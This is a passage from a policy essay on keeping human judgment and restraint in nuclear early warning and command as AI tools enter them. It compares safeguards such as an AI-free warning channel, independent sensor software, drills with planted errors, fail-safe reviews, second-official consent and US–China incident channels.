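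This is a good argument for making the promises, but it doesn't show that a second step will follow. Since 2022, more states have accepted the principle, but later national statements rarely mention advice, and the American wording of 2026 is looser than that of 2022. The US–Chinese dialogue could take up the missing details, though neither government has said that it will.

### Checking whether states keep their word

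The satellites that count missile silos can't show whether an officer questioned a warning before passing it on. Vaddi says that checking whether either country is keeping its promise would require understanding how its military uses AI, which is "obviously a well-kept secret". Herbert Lin's argument that inspectors would need to see the code actually running applies to both the final order and the advice. Checking the advice would also require knowing what the people do, because two warning centres could run identical software while officers in one examine the raw data and officers in the other approve whatever appears on the screen.

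The resolution doesn't solve this problem. It asks states to inform other governments about their policies voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, so they could describe their rules while keeping their practices secret. Such reports might still be useful, because a state that published a rule requiring officers to check the sensor data would at least give its own staff a standard to meet.

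Perry World House points out that much military AI has commercial origins. Companies and outside researchers already publish some of their standards and testing methods, which an agreement could cite more easily than a classified program. These standards and methods could help states agree on what counts as a well-tested model, but they would not show which model a rival had installed in a command centre.

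The United States told the UN in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (October 2025) that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements". That seems plausible for agreements about things sensors can detect, since software could search satellite images for new silos or hidden launchers. But sensors can detect almost nothing that would show whether people are keeping a promise to think for themselves before advising a president.

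Even a government that wanted to keep the broader promise might have trouble checking its own compliance. It would need to know which assessments reaching the president had come from software, including those that arrived through ordinary intelligence channels. Shanahan has warned that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they see, so a president could sincerely but wrongly tell a rival that people control everything critical to the decision.

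## Which safeguards would preserve human restraint

No published pledge specifies what an officer in a warning centre should check before passing an AI assessment upward. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements have to turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Few people have yet worked out what those safeguards would be. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* calls the specific recommendations to date "tentative and scattershot" and describes a new project to draw up a list of safeguards and try it in tabletop exercises.

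The table compares the proposals by which human friction each protects, which failure it does not prevent, how much it weakens assured use, and whether another state can verify it. The answers are rough, and a specialist could dispute several of them.

| Measure | Friction it protects | Failure it leaves open | Cost to assured use | Can another state check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning channel without AI | Doubt | Crews stop looking at it | Small | No |
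| Separate software for infrared and radar | Doubt, delay | An enemy fools both sensors | Some faint attacks missed | No |
| Crew judges before seeing the AI's view | Doubt | The crew's own mistaken fear | Up to half a minute | No |
| Display of uncertainty and dissent | Doubt | People under stress ignore it | Hesitation in a real attack | No |
| Required second opinion | Consent | Both people rely on one source | More real warnings held back | No |
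| Drills with planted machine errors | Doubt | Errors nobody thought to plant | Crews may take an attack for a drill | No |
| Bans on chosen tasks | Depends on the task | Software arrives through other systems | Fewer tailored options | No |
| Fail-safe review | Whichever it examines | Changes made after the review | Little | Only what a state publishes |
| Independent testing | Doubt | Conditions nobody has recorded | Slower adoption | Methods, but not results |
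| Law on human control | Consent to the final order | Bad advice | Almost none | The text, but not the practice |
| No reliance on launch under attack | Delay | Leaders may still choose to fire early | Silo missiles and command links at risk | Only through visible changes to forces |
| Second official's consent to launch | Consent | Both officials hear the same false report | Nobody reaches the second official | The law, but not the practice |
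| US–China incident channel | Doubt | Nobody answers | None | Yes, by calling |

A state can test a hotline, read another state's laws and count its missile silos by satellite, but it can't observe how that state's officers respond to what an AI system shows them. States would therefore adopt most of these measures for their own protection. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* likewise recommends self-imposed limits, because agreements that restrict AI are so hard to verify.

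### An independent source of doubt

Direct feeds from the sensors helped expose the fault of June 1980, which makes it the best historical test of a separate warning channel. A modern equivalent would give each centre that uses AI a second feed that no machine-learning system has filtered, ranked or summarized. This feed would still need software to turn sensor signals into warnings, but simple programs have long done that, and an officer could trace what they did.

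For civil nuclear power, specialists have suggested hybrid designs in which fixed rules or physics models corroborate an AI system's output, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. This approach also suits missile warning, because a simple program can flag an object that accelerates in a way no rocket can, even if the AI classifies it as a missile with high confidence.

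An unprocessed data feed is useful only if someone looks at it, and after two years of correct AI assessments most people probably wouldn't. A commander could assign one officer on each shift to work only from that feed. This would add salary costs but little delay, because the two channels would run in parallel. It would also help assured use, since the officer would still have the unprocessed feed if an enemy corrupted the AI.

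Commanders would need to decide beforehand what happens when the channels disagree. If both channels had to agree before the centre raised an alarm, it might dismiss a real attack that only the AI had detected. If either channel were enough, the AI-free channel could never stop a false alarm from the AI. The sensible rule is probably to report the disagreement and wait for the radar data.

Radar can confirm or refute an infrared warning only if the two systems' errors are independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) lists three factors that determine how risky a use of AI is, including the degree to which AI becomes a single point of failure. A model that interpreted both infrared and radar data would be a single point of failure.

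Separate sensors would need separate suppliers, training data and computers, and engineers could look for overlap by feeding the same fault into both systems. However, a tool that combined the raw signals from both sensors might detect a faint missile that neither would report alone. A centre could run this tool alongside the separate systems, provided nobody counted its alarm as the second confirmation.

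### What the crew sees, and when

The software could withhold its assessment until the crew had entered its own judgment and the reason for it. The emergency medicine studies support this order. The West Point participants also answered before they saw any advice, and they followed wrong advice at fairly low rates. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order helped.

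Crews could practice on ordinary events, since NORAD held 3,703 routine conferences in eighteen months, or almost seven a day. In an emergency, a timer could release the assessment after 30 seconds, about as long as Marsh allowed for the first evaluation, so an officer who froze wouldn't delay the warning.

Having the crew record their own judgment before seeing the software's could backfire if they were frightened. An officer who had just typed "attack" might stick to that judgment even when the software correctly identified the signal as sunlight. Sending both judgments to a senior officer would be safer than asking the crew to reconcile them, because the senior officer would at least learn that they differed.

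The display should also keep disagreement visible, as the conflicting screens of June 1980 did by accident. If a centre used a language model that gave different answers to the same question, the screen could show every answer.

The screen should also show the strength of the sensor's evidence separately from the analysts' earlier estimate of the chance of attack, so that an officer can tell how much of the AI's confidence comes from that estimate. The hypothetical sensor described earlier is 990 times as likely to give an alarm during an attack as when there is no attack. That ratio is the same in peacetime and in a crisis, as long as the sensor works equally well in both.

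It is much less certain that officers would use such a display. A better screen would have done little for the *Vincennes* officer who never looked at his console. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop generally agreed that psychologists need to do more research on how people react to different framings and styles of presentation.

Requiring a second opinion is a stronger measure, and its drawback is easier to calculate. Suppose each of two officers accepts 10 percent of false alarms and wrongly rejects 5 percent of real warnings. If they judge independently and both must accept a warning, only 1 percent of false alarms get through, but 9.75 percent of real warnings are rejected, almost twice as many as with one officer. If both officers read the same AI summary, close to 10 percent of false alarms could still get through, and the second approval would mostly provide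 reassurance.

A second AI model is a poor substitute for the second officer if it can see the first model's answer, because Tao's test of language models suggests it may copy the first model's error. Forwarding both officers' opinions, without letting either officer block the warning, would reduce the harm to assured use but let more false alarms reach the president.

### Drills with planted errors

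Two pieces of evidence suggest that crews should see their software fail. In Tao's small experiment, far fewer people followed the AI's advice to launch after it had made an obvious mistake, and the Patriot shootdowns showed the danger of training crews to trust a system. The Federation of American Scientists recommends training people to think critically about AI under high stress. Planting errors in the software's advice would be one way to do this.

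The drills would also measure the pass-through rate of real warning crews, which nobody has yet measured. If a crew caught the planted error in all 59 of 59 drills, its commanders could be 95 percent confident that it accepts fewer than 1 in 20 errors of that kind. They could then apply the break-even rule to a new tool with actual numbers. Shanahan's doubt that an exercise can reproduce a crisis still applies, and crews may be unusually alert if they suspect a drill.

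The drills are dangerous because simulated attacks caused the false alarms of January 1978 and November 1979. A drill on the live console would be realistic, but it could cause another false alarm or teach crews to treat a real attack as one more test. Equipment not connected to the warning network is much safer, although everyone who uses it will know it's a drill.

### Banning particular tasks

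A list of forbidden tasks would be firmer than a promise of human control. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavskikh, 2025) calls for future discussions to set red lines for the extent and type of AI integration. Kimball proposes two specific red lines. He would keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority and bar AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or revising them during a war.

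Physically separating AI systems from launch controls stops them from launching weapons by themselves. Unless a state wants automatic launch, this barely reduces its assurance that it can use its weapons when ordered. Separation does little about bad advice, because an officer can still read a false AI assessment aloud on the emergency conference call.

A ban on AI in wartime targeting would preserve a different source of delay, the hours that staff now need to prepare an unplanned option. But the president would lack the tailored options that Ford wants, and might either wait or choose a worse option from the existing plans.

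Bans are also hard to enforce at home. NC3 includes more than 200 separately managed programs, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and conventional forces share many of its systems. A rule against "AI in attack assessment" wouldn't cover an intelligence summary that another agency wrote with a language model. A government could more easily apply the ban to what reaches the president, for instance by excluding any assessment that no one has checked against its sources.

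### Reviews, tests and laws

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organization, wants each nuclear state to conduct fail-safe reviews. In these reviews, independent experts periodically look for ways that an accident, a mistake or an unauthorized person could cause nuclear use. Congress ordered an American review in the defense authorization act for 2022. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2022), an independent advisory committee had to examine the weapons, their command, control and communications systems (NC3), and the attack-warning network for dangers including false warnings. The organization's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the committee finished in 2024 and briefed Congress.

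The organization's examples of fail-safe measures are coded locks, safety switches on warheads and the two-person rule. These guard against an accidental detonation or an unauthorized launch, but they would not stop a president who believed a false warning and gave a valid order. AI advice makes that failure the most worrying.

An AI version of the review would have to start from different assumptions. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) identifies three that earlier reviews may have relied on: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment stays central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. It also points out that frontier AI developers generally don't understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A useful review would need people from both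 groups, with enough access to classified systems to trace every route by which AI output could reach the president.

Such a review could protect any kind of friction, because its members could examine how crews behave as well as how equipment works. Its main weakness is that software can change many times between reviews. The American committee finished its work before STRATCOM's commander told Congress in 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. Each major change in a warning tool should therefore probably trigger a smaller review.

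A state can review its own forces without another state's agreement, which makes such reviews more achievable than most arms control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners have held workshops with specialists and officials from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. The European Leadership Network (2025) thinks France and Britain could lead by example, though it concedes that Russia and China might not reciprocate. The European Leadership Network (2026) also urged the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states to consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe measures. It would be easy to check a statement but hard to check the review behind it unless the state published much of what it found.

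Independent testing would provide evidence for the review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a standard method for judging AI in NC3, with the Pentagon's chief AI office and STRATCOM leading its implementation. Both organizations know the systems, but they also have reasons to want them in service. Testers who answered to neither would be more likely to report that a tool wasn't ready.

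Testers would also struggle to estimate how likely the AI is to fail, a problem civil nuclear regulators already know about. MeriTalk, a technology news site, quotes a report on AI in that industry as finding that "no method exists" to quantify an AI component's probability of failure. Testers could do slightly better with a warning tool, but only in estimating how often it gives false alarms in peacetime. A sensible test would therefore include a trial with the AI switched off, to see whether the crew could still do the job.

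Legislation on human control has mostly concerned the final order. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to bar federal spending on autonomous systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a foreign policy group, has also published an argument for requiring a human in the loop by federal law. A binding statute would be harder to drop than a policy document and would barely weaken assured use. But it would protect human consent only at the final order, the one point where presidents already want to keep it.

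Congress could do more to preserve restraint by regulating the advice AI provides. It could require a label on every AI-written part of an assessment that reaches the president, as Shanahan suggests for generative AI. It could also require the Pentagon to report, in secret if necessary, how often crews accepted errors planted to test them. These rules would not slow a launch, and legislators would learn more about human control from either one than from another statement of principle.

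### Removing the deadline

By a generous estimate based on warning times, AI could save two and a half minutes. If the United States didn't need to fire its silo missiles before they were hit, the president wouldn't have to decide within the warning time. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends comparing any AI tool with changes in doctrine that might gain as much time at lower risk.

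Ending reliance on launch under attack would mean planning, training and buying forces on the assumption that the president will wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating. It preserves the option to delay, which was probably one of the strongest barriers to a Soviet launch in 1983. It also works when other safeguards fail, because even if the crew believes the AI and the commander believes the crew, the president can still wait for evidence that doesn't come from software.

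Supporters of the present posture answer that waiting invites attack. If Russia knew the silo missiles would stay in the ground, it could plan to destroy them there, along with bombers and command posts. It might then see some advantage in striking first. Allies who depend on American protection might also doubt that a damaged United States would retaliate.

The reply is that a strike on the silos wouldn't touch submarines, and Montoya and Kemp's simulation suggests that some silo missiles would survive too. A state can also stop relying on an option without promising never to use it, so an attacker still couldn't be sure of finding the missiles in their silos. For missiles, the reply seems stronger than the objection.

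The case for giving up early launch is weaker on command, because surviving submarines deter an attack only if someone can still send them an order, and a president who waits in Washington may die there. A state that gave up early launch would need mobile command posts, tested succession plans and communications that work after nuclear explosions. Kimball, who wants nuclear states to move away from prompt retaliation together, also warns that if AI continuously tracked an opponent's forces, including those at sea, it could reduce confidence that they would survive. The objection that giving up early launch weakens deterrence is already much harder to answer for a state with a small arsenal and no submarines on patrol.

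Sole authority is a separate problem, because a president can order a launch even when there is no warning of an attack. A law could require the consent of a second official, such as the vice president or the defense secretary. This would have little downside when the president initiates the launch, since there is time to find the official, but it could be a serious drawback when the president is responding to a warning. Suppose each official answers in time on 80 percent of occasions. If the law names one official, the order fails one time in five. If any one of three officials can consent, and their absences are independent, it fails less than 1 percent of the time, although a strike on Washington could kill all three.

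Congress could require a second official's consent only for launches before a confirmed nuclear explosion and let the president act alone afterwards. The requirement would then apply while a false alarm is possible, but not once the greater fear is that an attack will kill the leaders who must consent. The second official would still need different information from the president's, or both could easily make the same mistake.

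### What Washington and Beijing could do

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) presents an American perspective from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and a Chinese one from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their proposals. Sisson argued that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

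Sisson's rule would help warning crews more than its subject suggests. If an American AI agent disabled a Chinese warning link by mistake during a crisis, Chinese officers might treat the outage as a sign of attack, as NORAD's rules did, and no safeguard inside their own centre would reveal that it was an accident. The rule would not weaken assured use, though it would limit some freedom in cyber operations. Verifying compliance would be very hard, because the victim of an attack can't easily tell whether a person started it.

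A hotline could supply the missing explanation if someone answered, but Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins doubts that China would. Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon incident in February 2023, and she says Beijing may take days to settle on a response, far longer than a missile's flight. A hotline would therefore be of little use once an alarm is under way, though it could reasonably be used to explain a strange outage or a runaway program days earlier.

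Shared definitions would make two governments less likely to use the same words for different practices. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University has laid some groundwork. Brookings' *Glossary of Artificial Intelligence Terms* gives the American experts' definitions, and a Chinese team prepared a parallel glossary. A useful definition of human control would specify what the human must do, such as comparing an assessment with sensor data that the AI hasn't processed.

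Neither government had publicly endorsed the Sisson and Jiang proposals by mid-September. The summit later that month produced no formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). But in its summary of the summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Lonergan suggests judging these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. They have no means of enforcement or verification and don't restrain either side's AI, so she doesn't count them as arms control.

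Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that states like to keep their options open while a technology is young, which makes binding limits on AI unlikely soon. Voluntary steps leave those options open, but they can't reassure a government that expects to be deceived.

Such steps would be more valuable if states used them regularly. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* recommends regular tests of hotlines, crisis protocols that cover AI incidents, and a review of how states notify one another of exercises with autonomous systems. These notices also have to reach radar operators. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch probably didn't reach the Russian operators who detected it. Kimball also proposes that states report regularly to an international body of experts on the AI tools they use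 in nuclear command. Nobody could verify these reports, but they could still correct some exaggerated fears.

### A Petrov-like alarm with AI on the screen

Suppose that, in peacetime, sunlight on high cloud causes an American satellite to report five launches from one Russian missile field. An AI tool has analyzed the infrared data and returned "attack, 94 percent". The timings follow Marsh's account of a long-range missile.

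| Minutes after first detection | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | The crew sees "94 percent" first and finds nothing to contradict it | The crew studies the raw picture and enters "doubtful: five launches, no visible missiles" |
| 2.5 to 3 | The crew passes the figure upward | The AI's view appears, and both judgments go up, marked as conflicting and as based on one sensor |
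| 3 to 5.5 | A briefer gives the president the figure and a list of strikes | A briefer tells the president that no radar has confirmed the report and that waiting is an option |
| 5.5 to 9.5 | The same AI reads the radar data and reports a match | Separate software reads the radar data and finds nothing |

The crew's doubt helps early on, but the radar provides most of the protection against a false alarm. With the hypothetical sensors described earlier, a peacetime satellite alarm means about a 1 percent chance of attack, and an independent radar that detects nothing lowers it to roughly 1 in 10,000. In a crisis where the chance was 1 in 100 before the alarm, the alarm raises it to 91 percent and the same radar result lowers it to 9 percent. If the radar software repeats the satellite's result, its agreement adds no evidence, but the president still hears that two sensors have confirmed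 the attack.

Suppose instead that the crew is frightened and enters "attack". The separate radar still detects nothing, so the alarm probably ends a few minutes later. Ordinary officers could get through this version without someone like Petrov to doubt the alarm.

A 9 percent chance of attack during a crisis is still terrifying, and a president who expects to lose the silo missiles might fire anyway. A reported submarine launch is worse because, in Marsh's timeline, the president has at most three minutes after the radar step, and none if the radar is slow. An extra half-minute for the crew's judgment could use up much of that time. Better screens and second opinions do little at that point, but a war plan that still works if the president waits for the first explosion would help.
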